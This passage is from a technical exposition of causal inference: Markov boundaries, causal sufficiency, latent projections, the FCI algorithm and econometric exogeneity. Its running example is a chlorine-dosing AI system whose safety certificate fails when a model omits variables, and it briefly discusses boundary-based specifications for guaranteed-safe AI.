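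In other cases, several sets of covariates each meet the conditions for a causal Markov boundary, and which predicts best depends on the actual probabilities. A causal Markov boundary can also leave out something relevant. In one of the paper's graphs, an experimenter would want to use two covariates, but observational data determine the effect given either one and not given both, because adding the second opens a previously blocked path between action and outcome. The analyst has to use the more useful of the two and accept a forecast that is right on average but less specific to the case.

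Assuming faithfulness, the paper proves that the covariates in a causal Markov boundary always form a back-door set. This is a set that blocks every path between action and outcome that begins with an arrow into the action, so that

$$P(Y \mid do(a), w) = P(Y \mid a, w),$$

and the analyst can read the effect straight from the records. Every causal Markov boundary also lies inside the ordinary boundary, which makes the search much shorter. With 20 covariates there are more than a million sets to check, but if only five are in the ordinary boundary, there are 32. And whenever the interventional boundary is itself a causal Markov boundary, it coincides with the ordinary one. So forecasting and acting call for different variables only if the records include consequences of the action or lack something that influenced it.

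All this assumes a known graph. *Confounder Selection* (2022) describes what an analyst can do without one, starting from a set of covariates that is sufficient to remove confounding. Within that set, a blanket of the action is also sufficient, and so is a blanket of the outcome given the action. Suppose the log records rain, which crew was on duty (which affects only the dose) and the water temperature (which affects only illness). Rain and crew would then be enough, and so would rain and temperature. But the analyst has to assume that the starting set was sufficient, because this cannot be tested with observational data alone. *Confounding Equivalence in Causal Inference* gives a graphical test for whether two sets leave equal bias. They do when both are back-door sets or when the boundary of the action is the same in both.

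Experimental data can help. In some clinical trials, a hospital randomises the treatment of patients who agree to take part and keeps the same records for everyone else. Triantafillou and colleagues propose an algorithm that uses the large observational data set from these other patients to predict the results of the small trial. The better the predictions for a given set of covariates, the more weight the algorithm gives to pooling the two data sets rather than relying on the trial alone. In simulations, this improved the estimates of treatment effects.

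### Nearly complete blankets

Few practical models contain an exact blanket, so a modeller may want to know how much harm a small gap can do. The conditional mutual information

$$I(Y;R \mid B) = H(Y \mid B) - H(Y \mid B, R)$$

is the amount by which knowing the omitted variables $R$ would further reduce the uncertainty about $Y$. It is zero exactly when $B$ is a blanket. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns it into a limit on the error. For a yes-or-no outcome, and with information measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms),

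$$\text{average of } \bigl|P(Y \mid b, r) - P(Y \mid b)\bigr| \;\le\; \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\, I(Y;R \mid B)}.$$

In the operators' records, rain adds 0.0079 nats of information about illness once the dose is known. Leaving rain out can therefore shift the forecast by at most 6.3 percentage points on average. The true average shift is 1.9 points, so the bound holds but is loose.

Suppose the operators had followed the weather more strictly, choosing the high dose on 99.9% of rainy days and 0.1% of dry days. The dose then predicts the weather almost perfectly, so rain adds only 0.000054 nats, and the bound drops to about half a percentage point. A modeller might well leave rain out for that reason. The resulting model predicts illness after 5.0% of high-dose days and 2.0% of low-dose days, so a verifier with a 4% limit certifies the low dose. Once the AI system sets the low dose every day, illness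 follows 6.0% of days. The forecast is four percentage points too low, an error about eight times the bound.

The inequality still holds, but its average is taken over the logged days, when a low dose hardly ever coincided with rain. Under the new system, half of all low-dose days are rainy. The more closely the old policy tracked the omitted variable, the smaller the measured information and the less useful it is for judging any other policy. A small value is therefore reassuring for someone forecasting under the old policy, but it can be a warning sign for someone who plans to change it.

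Even for the forecaster, the bound limits only the average error. In 10,000 days under the strict operators, about five rainy days would have a low dose. On those days the model predicts 2%, but the true probability is 10%.

### Blankets as physical boundaries

The term has acquired a second meaning in theories of life and mind. The neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle holds that any self-organising system must minimise a quantity called free energy, an upper limit on how surprising the system's observations are. In this literature, a Markov blanket often means the real boundary between a system and its surroundings, such as a cell membrane.

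Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, trace this use largely to a simulation that Friston published in 2013. In it, particles move through a fluid and affect each other at short range until they settle into a blob. Friston recorded which particles influenced which, took the eight most densely connected as the "internal" states, and found their blanket in the usual way, by taking their parents, children and children's other parents. He classed blanket particles as "sensory" if external particles influenced them and as "active" otherwise. When plotted in space, the blanket surrounds the internal particles like a membrane. Bruineberg and colleagues find this unsurprising, since the particles are densely packed and interact mainly with their neighbours. They also point out that the result depends on the modeller's choices. Friston counted electrochemical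 influences but not the mechanical forces in the same simulation, and a different threshold for what counts as a connection would have produced a different network.

"The Emperor's New Markov Blankets" mainly objects that the literature first treats a Markov blanket as a property of models and then as a property of things. It quotes a paper that first says a boundary "can be described as" a Markov blanket, and a page later refers to a system's "boundary, known technically as a Markov blanket". To keep the two ideas apart, it calls the statistical tool a Pearl blanket and the supposed physical boundary a Friston blanket.

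One of their counterexamples is the knee-jerk reflex, in which a doctor's hammer and a command from the patient's brain can both activate the same neurons in the spine. The hammer and the command are therefore parents of the same variable, which puts the hammer in the command's Markov blanket even though it isn't part of the patient. Similarly, the Markov boundary of illness in the chlorine graph includes a newspaper report, which is not part of the physical boundary of the people who fell ill. The paper adds that conditional independence is relative to a model, so a modeller who splits one cause into several steps changes the blanket.

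The journal printed their article with 35 commentaries. In his commentary, Friston answers that the two kinds of blanket are the same construct, with one version formulated for systems that change over time. He agrees that he uses the construct to model real boundaries and that no single blanket is privileged, but denies that this makes the choice of blanket arbitrary. Ramstead (2021), in *The empire strikes back*, also disputes the distinction. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, find the distinction helpful but too sharp, and prefer a continuum between treating blankets as useful tools and treating them as real.

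The philosopher Mark Sprevak defends a more modest realism. People can discuss somebody's mean coffee consumption without mistaking the mathematical quantity for the actual drinking, because they have agreed on what to count. Similarly, a researcher has to decide what kind of agent is at issue (a cell, a person, a nation) before asking where it ends, and should expect different answers for different kinds. Marco Facchin sees a circularity here, because a blanket is always the blanket of some target, so a researcher must already have picked out the system before looking for its blanket.

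Bruineberg and colleagues reply that the two blankets are not the same. The present state of a simple random process separates its past from its future, so it is a Pearl blanket, but Friston's later papers exclude it from the blankets that his theory is about. Those papers add a condition on which parts of a system may influence each other directly. This seems to settle the narrower point that conditional independence alone does not yield a physical boundary. Sprevak's defence still holds, but it relies on the extra assumptions that the critics wanted people to state.

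### Intact boundaries as a safety requirement

Some AI safety researchers want to use blankets in this second sense to specify what an AI system must not do. In 2022, Andrew Critch proposed defining the boundary of a living system as a Markov blanket that persists over time. The environment at one moment may affect the inside at the next only through the boundary, and conditional mutual information measures any departure from this condition. David Dalrymple, one of the originators of guaranteed-safe AI, has suggested basing safety specifications on such boundaries. A verifier would then check whether an AI system leaves people's boundaries intact. The advantage is that nobody would have to write down everything people value.

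Facchin's circle doesn't prevent this, because whoever writes a specification can begin by naming whom it protects. A harder problem is that harm can pass through an intact blanket. Contaminated water enters the body by the mouth, which any sensible model would treat as part of the boundary. The person falls ill, yet the conditional independence holds, because the inside still depends on the waterworks only through the boundary. A specification would also have to limit what may cross the boundary.

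The verifier would also detect only the routes that its world model represents. If a chemical passes through the skin and the model has no variable for that, the boundary will appear intact. Measuring leaks in recorded data does not solve this problem, because a leak that is negligible under the policy that produced the records may be large under the AI system's policy.

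## Causal sufficiency: no omitted common causes

Most of the errors so far arise because rain influences both the dose and illness, and the model or the log omits it. Causal sufficiency rules out such omissions. Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, in *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, call a set of variables causally sufficient for a population if it contains every common cause of two or more of its members. They exempt common causes that have the same value throughout the population.

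Because of this exemption, a set can be sufficient for one population and not for another. Suppose the waterworks has records only from a summer without rain. For that summer, dose and illness are causally sufficient, and the recorded illness rates of 1% after a high dose and 2% after a low one are the true effects of the two doses. In autumn the two variables are no longer sufficient. A certificate that relies on causal sufficiency must therefore specify the population it covers.

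Which variables a model must include also depends on how a common cause is defined. Spirtes and colleagues define a common cause of two variables as one that affects each of them by some route that avoids the other. Air pressure is then a common cause of dose and illness, since it influences both by bringing rain. Read strictly, this definition requires including air pressure even in a model that already has rain. In *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, Spirtes requires only variables that directly cause two members of the set. Once rain is in the set, it is the only member that air pressure directly causes, so air pressure can be left out.

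Some definitions of causal sufficiency, such as the one in *Learning high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with latent and selection variables* (2011), also rule out unmeasured selection variables, which determine which cases enter the data. The news report would be a selection variable if the city recorded illness only on days with a report. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) uses the term in an unrelated philosophical sense, for a set of values that is enough to bring about another.

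### What a modeller may leave out

A causally sufficient set can omit its members' effects, such as the news report, and intermediate steps, such as tap chlorine. It can also omit any cause that influences only one member.

Spirtes and colleagues use an electronic AND gate to show what happens when a model omits a cause of only one variable. The gate's output wire carries current only if both input wires do. The second input is on 40% of the time, whatever the state of the first. An observer who cannot see the second input finds that the output is on 40% of the time when the first input is on, and never when it is off. The gate looks random to this observer, although it is deterministic. If someone switches the first input on, the output will still be on 40% of the time, because doing so does not affect the second input.

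Now suppose one hidden switch controls both inputs and is on half the time. In the records, the output is on whenever the first input is on. But forcing current into the first input would turn the output on only half the time.

An intermediate step can also be a common cause. Chlorine reduces illness and corrodes pipes, so a model that includes rain, dose, illness and corrosion but omits tap chlorine is not causally sufficient. The model still gives the right effect of the dose on illness and on corrosion. It would be misleading only about the effect of corrosion on illness. People fall ill less often on days when there is enough chlorine to corrode the pipes, so corrosion would seem to protect them.

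### Marginalising a variable out of the graph

The latent projection shows what is left of a causal graph after a modeller marginalises some of its variables. Richardson, Evans and colleagues (2017), in *Nested Markov Properties for Acyclic Directed Mixed Graphs*, give two rules for drawing it:

- Draw $V \to W$ if the original graph has a chain of arrows from $V$ to $W$ with nothing but removed variables in between.
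- Draw $V \leftrightarrow W$ if a path joins $V$ and $W$ through removed variables only, none of them is a collider on the path, and the path has an arrowhead at both $V$ and $W$.

| Removed from the chlorine graph | Edges of the projection |
|---|---|
| Tap chlorine | $U \to A$, $U \to Y$, $A \to Y$, $A \to N$, $Y \to N$ |
| Rain | $A \to C$, $C \to Y$, $A \leftrightarrow Y$, $A \to N$, $Y \to N$ |
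| Both | $A \to Y$, $A \leftrightarrow Y$, $A \to N$, $Y \to N$ |

Removing tap chlorine from the graph only shortens a causal chain. Removing rain leaves a two-headed edge between dose and illness, which marks an omitted common cause. When both variables are removed, two edges connect dose and illness, one for the effect of the dose and one for the confounding. *Model-oriented Graph Distances via Partially Ordered Sets* (2025) notes that the order of removal makes no difference. Causal sufficiency amounts to the claim that the projection, the graph over the remaining variables, has no two-headed edges.

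d-separation carries over to these graphs almost unchanged. A variable counts as a collider wherever two arrowheads meet at it, including those of two-headed edges. Richardson and colleagues prove that the projection then implies exactly the independences that the original graph implied among the remaining variables.

A two-headed edge can stand for one hidden common cause, such as rain or the season, or for many at once. *Identification In Missing Data Models Represented By Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2019) points out that a projection represents infinitely many graphs with hidden variables, and that the same causal effects can be identified from the observed data in all of them.

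### Effects that the records still determine

An analyst can still estimate some effects correctly without causal sufficiency. The best-known condition for this is the back-door condition, which Pearl (1995) set out in *Causal diagrams for empirical research*. The log must contain a set of variables, called a back-door set, that blocks every path to the outcome that begins with an arrow into the action. None of these variables may be an effect of the action. The analyst can then use this set in place of rain in the adjustment formula.

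In a causally sufficient set, the direct causes of an action always meet the condition. The records therefore determine the effect of any variable in the set on any other, provided every relevant combination of values occurs. When sufficiency fails, the records may determine the effects for only some pairs.

Suppose the operators worked in a windowless control room and knew about the weather only through a gauge, which shows cloudy water on 90% of rainy days and 10% of dry days. They chose the high dose on 87.5% of days with a cloudy reading and 12.5% of days with a clear one. Records of dose and illness alone look the same as before, with illness after 4.2% of high doses and 3.6% of low ones. But the log now includes the gauge:

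| Gauge reading | Illness after high dose | Illness after low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudy | 4.6% | 9.2% |
| Clear | 1.4% | 2.8% |
| Average, weighted by share of all days | 3.0% | 6.0% |

The averages are correct even though nobody recorded rain. The gauge reading, dose and illness are not a causally sufficient set, because rain influences both the reading and illness. But the only back-door path from dose to illness runs through the gauge reading, and conditioning on the reading blocks it.

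A safety case about one output and one outcome therefore needs much less than causal sufficiency. It requires correct knowledge of what determined the output in the records, but many other common causes can remain unknown. (If the system picked doses at random, there would be no back-door paths at all.) A mistake about what determined the output can bias the result. If the operators had a window after all and dosed by the weather whatever the gauge showed, the same calculation would give 3.6% and 4.9%. The doses would still be ranked correctly, but the estimated benefit of the high dose would be less than half its true size.

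Choosing the variables one at a time can also go wrong. Suppose the waterworks alternates between an old gauge and a new one, and the operators dose differently with each. The reading is a collider on the path dose ← gauge type → reading ← rain → illness, so adjusting for the reading alone opens that path, and the analyst has to adjust for gauge type as well. *Causal diagrams for epidemiologic research* (1999) describes shortcomings in epidemiologists' traditional criteria for confounding when there are several potential confounders.

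Even without a gauge, the log may be enough if it includes tap chlorine. The dose affects illness only through tap chlorine, and rain affects tap chlorine only through the dose. The analyst can therefore estimate the effect of the dose on tap chlorine directly from the records. To find the effect of tap chlorine on illness, the analyst adjusts for the dose. On days with too little chlorine, illness follows 10.1% of high doses and 4.3% of low ones. The operators used each dose equally often, so the average is 7.2%. On days with enough chlorine, the average is 1.2%. Averaging over rain gave the same two figures, so combining the two steps gives the same illness rates as before, 3.0% for the high dose and 6.0% for the low one.

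This method, front-door adjustment, would fail if the dose also affected illness in some other way, for example by making the water taste so bad that people drank from a well. Tap chlorine is harmless to omit while rain is in the model, but without rain, the analyst needs tap chlorine to find the right answer.

### Searching for a graph when causes may be hidden

These calculations start from a known graph. Search algorithms try to infer the graph from independences in recorded data, and the simplest of them assume causal sufficiency. The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm does not require causal sufficiency, but according to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), it still assumes that each variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes once the hidden variables are included, that the data are faithful to the graph, and that the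 statistical tests of independence give correct results.

Take the storm bulletin that nobody acts on, and suppose its developers alternate at random between two versions of the software. One warns on 99% of rainy days and 19% of dry days, the other on 81% and 1%. The log contains the version, the bulletin and illness, but not rain. FCI works roughly as follows:

1. It joins every pair of variables by an edge with a circle at each end, which means that nothing is yet known about its direction.
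2. It looks for a set of variables that makes each pair independent. If it finds one, it deletes the edge and remembers the set. Version and illness are independent without any further knowledge, so their edge goes and the remembered set is empty.
3. It looks for variables with edges to two others that have no edge between them. If the middle variable is not in the remembered set, it must be a collider, and FCI puts arrowheads into it. The bulletin is such a variable.
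4. It applies further rules to replace as many of the remaining circles as possible.

The collider's effect also appears in the data. On days with a warning, illness follows 5.3% of the time with the version that warns more readily and 5.9% of the time with the other version, whose warnings are better evidence of rain.

An arrowhead means that the variable it points to is not a cause of the variable at the other end. So FCI correctly rules out the bulletin as a cause of illness, even if there are hidden causes. The illness end of the edge still has a circle, because illness might influence the bulletin, or something hidden might influence both. A method that assumed sufficiency would have drawn an arrow from illness to the bulletin. The developers know that the bulletin comes out before anybody falls ill, so they can forbid that arrow in FCI, which leaves a two-headed edge.

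FCI can also establish that one variable causes another. Suppose the crew on duty and the price of chlorine are independent of each other, both influence the dose, and neither is informative about tap chlorine once the dose is known. If a hidden variable influenced both the dose and tap chlorine, the dose would be a collider between the crew and that variable, and knowing the dose would make the crew informative about tap chlorine. The same would happen if tap chlorine influenced the dose. Since the crew is not informative, the dose must cause tap chlorine. Results of this kind go back to *Detecting Causal Relations in the Presence of Unmeasured Variables* (Spirtes, 2013), a paper from 1991. The paper also notes that a correlation between two variables, with nothing else measured, is never enough to tell whether one causes the other or a hidden variable causes both.

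FCI outputs a partial ancestral graph, which summarises all the ancestral graphs (simplified graphs for systems with hidden variables) that fit the independences in the data. *Causal evidence for the primordiality of colours in trans-Neptunian objects* (2025) applies FCI to icy bodies beyond Neptune. In its graphs, a plain arrow stands for a cause, a two-headed arrow for a hidden common cause, and a circle for uncertainty about that end of the edge.

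A plain arrow in an ancestral graph does not rule out an omitted common cause. An ancestral graph has at most one edge between two variables, so where the latent projection has both $A \to Y$ and $A \leftrightarrow Y$, the ancestral graph has only $A \to Y$. That arrow would be correct for the operators' log, since the dose does affect illness, but it would not mean that the recorded rates of 4.2% and 3.6% are the effects of the two doses. A two-headed edge does not show what the confounder is, since, as *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out, a method can detect confounding without identifying the confounder.

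With perfect information about independences, FCI's full set of rules gives the most informative partial ancestral graph possible, according to *Federated Causal Discovery Across Heterogeneous Datasets under Latent Confounding* (2026). Any circles that remain are therefore due to the limits of what independences can reveal, not to the algorithm. *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013) reports that the output is generally even less informative if the data may also suffer from selection bias.

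But independences are not all there is in the data. In the waterworks with two gauges, no two of gauge type, reading, dose and illness are independent, whatever else is known. FCI would return a graph with an edge between every pair and a circle at every end. An analyst who knows the graph can still calculate the effect of the dose, and the records contain a pattern that FCI does not use. Writing $m$ for the type of gauge and $g$ for its reading, the sum

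$$\sum_g P(Y \mid m,g,a)\,P(g \mid m)$$

comes to 3.0% for a high dose and 6.0% for a low one with either gauge. Richardson and colleagues analyse a graph of exactly this shape and show that its latent projection implies such constraints as well as independences.

### When an omitted common cause does no harm

An omitted common cause does not always bias the estimated effects. Interventional sufficiency, a weaker property than causal sufficiency, requires only that some causal model containing just the chosen variables gives the right probabilities, both for passive observation and after interventions. Every causally sufficient set has this property, and so do some sets that omit a common cause.

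Suppose "weather" is a single variable with four equally likely values: calm and dry, calm and wet, windy and dry, windy and wet. The operators raise the dose when it is windy, and only wet weather makes people ill. Weather is then a common cause of dose and illness, so a model without it is not causally sufficient. But wind and rain are independent, so high-dose days are no wetter than the others, and the recorded rates are the true effects. If the modeller splits weather into wind and rain, neither is a common cause, and dose and illness become causally sufficient even though nothing in the world has changed.

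No rule can identify from the graph alone the cases where omitting a common cause introduces no bias, because in most systems with the same graph the omission would introduce it. Interventional sufficiency is closer to what a verifier needs, since a certificate depends on whether the model's probabilities are right, not on whether the model includes every common cause. Experiments can refute interventional sufficiency directly, by producing results that the model does not predict, but they can confirm it only for the interventions that have been tried.

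### Objections to the definition

Philosophers have found several faults in the definition. One is that, taken literally, it can require variables that cannot appear in one model together. Rain before midnight, rain after midnight and the night's total rainfall may all count as common causes of dose and illness. But the first two determine the total, so a model with all three would include impossible combinations, such as 5 mm before midnight, 5 mm after it and a total of 20 mm. Probabilities conditional on those combinations are undefined. The obvious repair is to require only common causes that can vary separately from the variables already in the model. This change does not affect the chlorine example.

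A deeper objection is that "direct cause" has a meaning only relative to a set of variables. If that set is the one under examination, the condition is trivial, because a variable outside the set cannot be a direct cause relative to it. If it is a larger set, we have to show that the larger set represents the causes correctly. That seems to require the larger set to be causally sufficient, and showing this requires a still larger set, and so on without end.

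Spirtes and colleagues avoid the triviality by defining a common cause relative to just three variables, the cause and its two effects. They do not define causation itself, and they assume there are facts about what would happen if one of the three were changed. *Causal discovery with endogenous context variables* (2024) instead defines sufficiency relative to a stated causal model. Both approaches stop the regress in the definition, but a modeller who wants to show that nothing outside the model influences both dose and illness still needs causal knowledge about things outside the model. For a safety case, this need for outside knowledge is a more serious objection than the regress in the definition.

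The definition also misses correlations that have no common cause. In an example by the philosopher Elliott Sober, bread prices in England and the sea level in Venice have both risen for two centuries, so they are strongly correlated, but neither causes the other and no common cause explains the correlation. The two variables are therefore causally sufficient. Yet under the usual rule for causal graphs, that variables with no causal connection are independent, a modeller would have to draw an arrow between them. Similarly, if the dose at the waterworks rose for years because chlorine was getting cheaper, while an ageing population fell ill more often, high doses would look harmful even in a city without rain. Comparing only days from the same year would largely remove this correlation, but causal sufficiency doesn't require that comparison.

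### Requiring causal relations to survive new variables

One proposed replacement is monotonicity. A model is monotonic if every direct or indirect causal relation in it would remain after adding any further variables, provided they create no impossible combinations. This exception deals with the rainfall totals. There is no regress, because the larger model used as a check need not be monotonic or causally sufficient. Sober's example fails the condition, as it should. Once the model includes what drives the sea level in Venice, such as melting ice and sinking land, bread prices give no further information about the sea level, and the arrow between them disappears.

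Monotonicity is in one respect easier to refute than causal sufficiency, because a critic only has to find one variable whose addition makes an arrow disappear and doesn't have to show that it is a common cause. But monotonicity is no easier to establish. Infinitely many variables could be added, so nobody can be certain that a model is monotonic, and the proposal treats monotonicity as an ideal to approach.

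Monotonicity also protects too little for a safety case. The model with only dose and illness has an arrow from dose to illness. Adding rain, tap chlorine or the news to it never removes the dose from the causes of illness, because the dose really is a cause. The model therefore passes all these checks, even though it made the high dose look harmful and led the verifier to certify the low one. Monotonicity concerns only whether a causal relation exists, but a limit on the probability of harm depends on the relation's size, which causal sufficiency also protects.

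### Combining separate studies

Combining many small studies, each covering some of the variables, may not make up for what each one omits, even when there are no hidden common causes. Mayo-Wilson shows this in *The Limits of Piecemeal Causal Inference*. In his main example, intelligence affects admission to college only by improving grades and test scores, and four studies each measure three of these four variables. The study without test scores finds that intelligence still predicts admission among students with the same grades, because intelligence also affects admission through test scores. The study without grades finds the same among students with the same test scores. None of the four studies can rule out a direct effect of intelligence on admission. A single study of all four variables could, because intelligence stops predicting admission once both grades and test scores are known.

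Mayo-Wilson's theorems describe how bad the problem can get, assuming faithfulness and perfect knowledge of the independences within each study. If researchers can study every combination of variables except the full set, two theories that fit all the studies can each contain at most one direct link that the other lacks. Smaller studies leave more open. With $n$ variables and at most $k$ in any study, one theory can have

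$$\binom{n-k+1}{2}$$

direct links that another lacks, although both fit every study. For 20 variables studied five at a time, that is 120 links out of a possible 190.

Nothing is lost if the true graph has fewer than $2k-2$ links, which is eight for studies of five variables. For a fixed study size, the share of all possible graphs for which something is lost approaches 100% as the total number of variables grows. This calculation treats every graph as equally likely, but Mayo-Wilson cautions that real systems may be simpler than most possible graphs. He also does not know how quickly the share rises.

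Separate studies can also fail to determine the size of an effect, even when everybody agrees on the graph. Suppose the waterworks publishes how often it used each dose in each kind of weather, the hospital publishes how often illness followed each kind of weather, and a regulator publishes how often illness followed each dose. Nobody publishes all three variables for the same days. Given these tables, even with unlimited data, the illness rate under a policy of always using the high dose could be anywhere from 2.6% to 6.0%. The tables show that the high dose is three percentage points safer than the low one, but not whether it keeps illness within the 4% limit.

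## Weak and strong exogeneity: when the origin of an input can be ignored

Somebody chose every dose in the chlorine log by some rule, and an analyst who wants to know how illness depends on the dose would prefer not to model that rule too. Leaving out the rule differs from leaving out rain or tap chlorine because it omits the equation that generates a variable already in the model. Economists call an input exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside, when they can take its values as given.

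Whether analysts can ignore the origin of an input depends on what they want to know. Koopmans (1950), in *When is an Equation System Complete for Statistical Purposes?*, observed that economic theorists judge the completeness of a system of equations by its purpose. Engle, Hendry and Richard (1979), in *Exogeneity*, built on that article. They call an input exogenous for a particular purpose if an analyst can take its values as given without losing relevant information from the data. The journal version, *Exogeneity* (1983), distinguishes weak exogeneity for estimation, strong exogeneity for forecasting and super exogeneity for policy changes.

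### Splitting the model in two

Write $z_t$ for the input on day $t$ and $y_t$ for the outcome. Their joint probability, given everything recorded earlier, always splits into a conditional part and a marginal part:

$$f(y_t, z_t \mid \text{past}) = f(y_t \mid z_t, \text{past};\, \lambda_1)\; f(z_t \mid \text{past};\, \lambda_2).$$

The conditional part describes how the outcome depends on the input, and the marginal part describes where the input comes from. The symbols $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ stand for the parameters of the two parts, the unknown numbers that an analyst has to estimate. The input is weakly exogenous for the parameters of interest if two requirements hold:

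- the parameters of interest depend only on $\lambda_1$;
- $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are variation free, which means that any permitted value of one can occur together with any permitted value of the other.

The analyst can then throw the marginal part away and estimate the parameters of interest just as precisely as before.

Take the operators' 10,000 days of records, without the column for rain. Let $r_H$ and $r_L$ be the illness rates after high and low doses, and let $s$ be the share of days with a high dose. The probability of the whole log is

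$$\underbrace{r_H^{210}(1-r_H)^{4790}\; r_L^{180}(1-r_L)^{4820}}_{\text{conditional part}}\;\times\;\underbrace{s^{5000}(1-s)^{5000}}_{\text{marginal part}}.$$

The log is most probable when $r_H$ is 4.2% and $r_L$ is 3.6%, whatever the value of $s$. The dose is therefore weakly exogenous for these two rates, but not for the overall illness rate of 3.9%, which equals $s\,r_H + (1-s)\,r_L$ and so depends on how often the operators chose each dose.

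The dose is also not weakly exogenous for the effects of dosing, 3.0% and 6.0%, because those can't be calculated from $r_H$ and $r_L$. So an input can be weakly exogenous in a model that omits a common cause, and the analyst then gets a good estimate of something other than the causal effect. Pollock, in *Weak Exogeneity*, remarks that Engle and his co-authors changed the meaning of "exogenous" so much that it can apply to equations with no causal interpretation. Pearl (2010), in *Exogeneity Revisited*, criticizes the definition for not separating statistical parameters from causal ones.

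Weak exogeneity is more useful when the log records rain. The dose is then weakly exogenous for the four probabilities of illness given dose and weather. The adjustment formula needs only these probabilities and the frequency of rain.

### A regression that finds the wrong slope

The requirement that the parameters of interest depend only on the conditional part can fail even in a model with just two normally distributed variables. Chlorine reacts with organic matter in water to form by-products, some of them harmful. Suppose that each milligram of chlorine per litre produces 2 micrograms of by-product, and the operators aim for a dose of 3 milligrams. The pump's true dose varies around this target with a variance of 1, and the meter records the dose with its own error, also with a variance of 1.

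Let $z$ be the recorded dose, with mean $\mu$, and let $y$ be the level of by-product. The mean of $y$ is $\beta\mu$ with $\beta = 2$, so $\beta$ is the number that matters to anyone thinking of changing the target. The day-to-day relationship under a single target depends on a different number, the covariance of $y$ and $z$ divided by the variance of $z$:

$$\gamma = \frac{\text{cov}(y,z)}{\text{var}(z)} = \frac{2}{2} = 1.$$

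The meter's error doubles the variance of the recorded dose but adds nothing to the covariance, because it has no effect on the water. For normal variables, the expected level of by-product given the recorded dose is

$$E(y \mid z) = \beta\mu + \gamma(z-\mu) = (\beta-\gamma)\,\mu + \gamma z,$$

which here equals $3 + z$.

A regression of by-product on recorded dose therefore gives a slope of 1, no matter how much data the log contains. An analyst who used this slope to predict the effect of raising the target from 3 to 4 would expect the average by-product level to rise from 6 to 7, but it would rise to 8. If a safety specification limited the average to 7.5, a verifier relying on the regression would wrongly approve the change.

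*An Automatic Test of Super Exogeneity* (Hendry and Santos, 2010) derives this formula for a more general model. The formula implies that the condition for weak exogeneity is $\beta = \gamma$. A perfect meter would satisfy this condition, because the variance of $z$ would fall to 1 and $\gamma$ would rise to 2. The leftover term $(\beta-\gamma)\mu$ would then vanish, leaving $E(y \mid z) = 2z$, and the analyst could ignore both the target and the scatter of the pump.

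The analyst can still recover $\beta$ from the faulty meter's records if they know that water without chlorine contains no by-product. Dividing the average level of by-product (6) by the average recorded dose (3) gives the correct value, 2. But the average recorded dose belongs to the marginal part of the model, which weak exogeneity would have allowed the analyst to discard.

Hendry and Santos consider a different application, in which people act on what they expect but the data include only what happened. For example, if wages respond to expected inflation, actual inflation is an imperfect measure of what influenced wages, much like the reading on the faulty meter.

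The analyst could not have noticed the problem by checking whether the recorded dose is correlated with the regression's errors, because least squares, the usual method of fitting a regression, chooses the slope that makes this correlation zero. If the same data are written as $y = 2z + u$, the error $u$ is correlated with $z$, because it offsets the meter's mistakes. Leamer (1985), in *Vector Autoregressions for Causal Inference?*, makes the point with an equation $y = bx + Z$, where $Z$ is unobserved. Anyone can rewrite it as $y = (b+1)x + W$, with $W = Z - x$, and if $Z$ averages zero for every value of $x$, then $W$ does not, so whether $x$ counts as exogenous depends on which coefficient the analyst means.

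This is one reason Engle and colleagues define exogeneity by the distribution of observable variables rather than by the behaviour of errors. A zero correlation with the errors may be a hypothesis about the world, or may only reflect how somebody constructed the errors.

### When the two parts constrain each other

Variation freedom can fail too, though the consequences are milder. Pollock gives the example of a farm market in which this year's price depends on this year's supply, and farmers decide how much to grow by looking at last year's price. With price $p$ and quantity $q$ in logarithms, measured from their averages,

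$$p_t = \beta q_t + \varepsilon_t, \qquad q_t = \pi p_{t-1} + \nu_t.$$

An analyst who wants $\beta$ can normally estimate it from the price equation and ignore the supply equation. But substituting the supply equation into the price equation shows that each year's price contains $\beta\pi$ times last year's. If the analyst is sure that the market settles down after a disturbance, $\beta\pi$ must lie between −1 and 1. If $\pi$ is 0.8, for example, $\beta$ must lie between −1.25 and 1.25. Under this restriction, the supply equation carries information about $\beta$, so supply is no longer weakly exogenous for it.

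If the analyst ignores the farmers, the estimate still approaches the true $\beta$ as the data grow. This only wastes some information, whereas more data would not correct the error caused by the faulty meter. *Granger Causality, Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis* (White and Pettenuzzo, 2010) therefore does not require weak exogeneity in its framework for policy analysis. This may make estimates less precise, but it lets the method also cover systems where weak exogeneity fails.

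An AI system's outputs could violate variation freedom in a similar way. If engineers had tuned the dosing rule using what they already knew about the waterworks, the rule would be evidence about how illness responds to chlorine. A safety analyst could ignore that evidence, but the estimate would be less precise.

Variation freedom concerns only which combinations of parameters are possible. Hendry and Santos note that it does not rule out $\lambda_1$ changing when somebody changes $\lambda_2$.

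### Feedback

Forecasting more than one step ahead requires something further, because by then the outcome may have influenced the input. The relevant condition takes its name from the economist Clive Granger. The outcome does not Granger-cause the input if past outcomes add nothing to a prediction of the input from its own past:

$$f(z_t \mid \text{past } z, \text{past } y) = f(z_t \mid \text{past } z).$$

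An input is strongly exogenous if it is weakly exogenous and the outcome does not Granger-cause it.

Despite its name, Granger causality is about prediction. Leamer would rather call it "precedence", since the tests detect whether one variable regularly comes before another. If the storm bulletin that nobody acts on comes out the evening before, yesterday's bulletin helps to predict today's illness, and so Granger-causes it, without making anyone ill. White and Pettenuzzo prove that Granger causality coincides with real causal influence if, given suitable covariates, past values are independent of the unobserved shocks to the system. In the bulletin example, the covariate needed is rain. Methods for testing such relations from records have long existed. *Testing the exogeneity specification in the complete dynamic simultaneous equation model* (1978), for example, derives several for systems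 of simultaneous equations.

To see why feedback matters, suppose the waterworks now has an accurate meter and that half of any excess by-product stays in the tank overnight. Measured from their usual levels, by-product and dose follow

$$y_t = 0.5\,y_{t-1} + 2z_t + e_t, \qquad z_t = \pi y_{t-1} + v_t,$$

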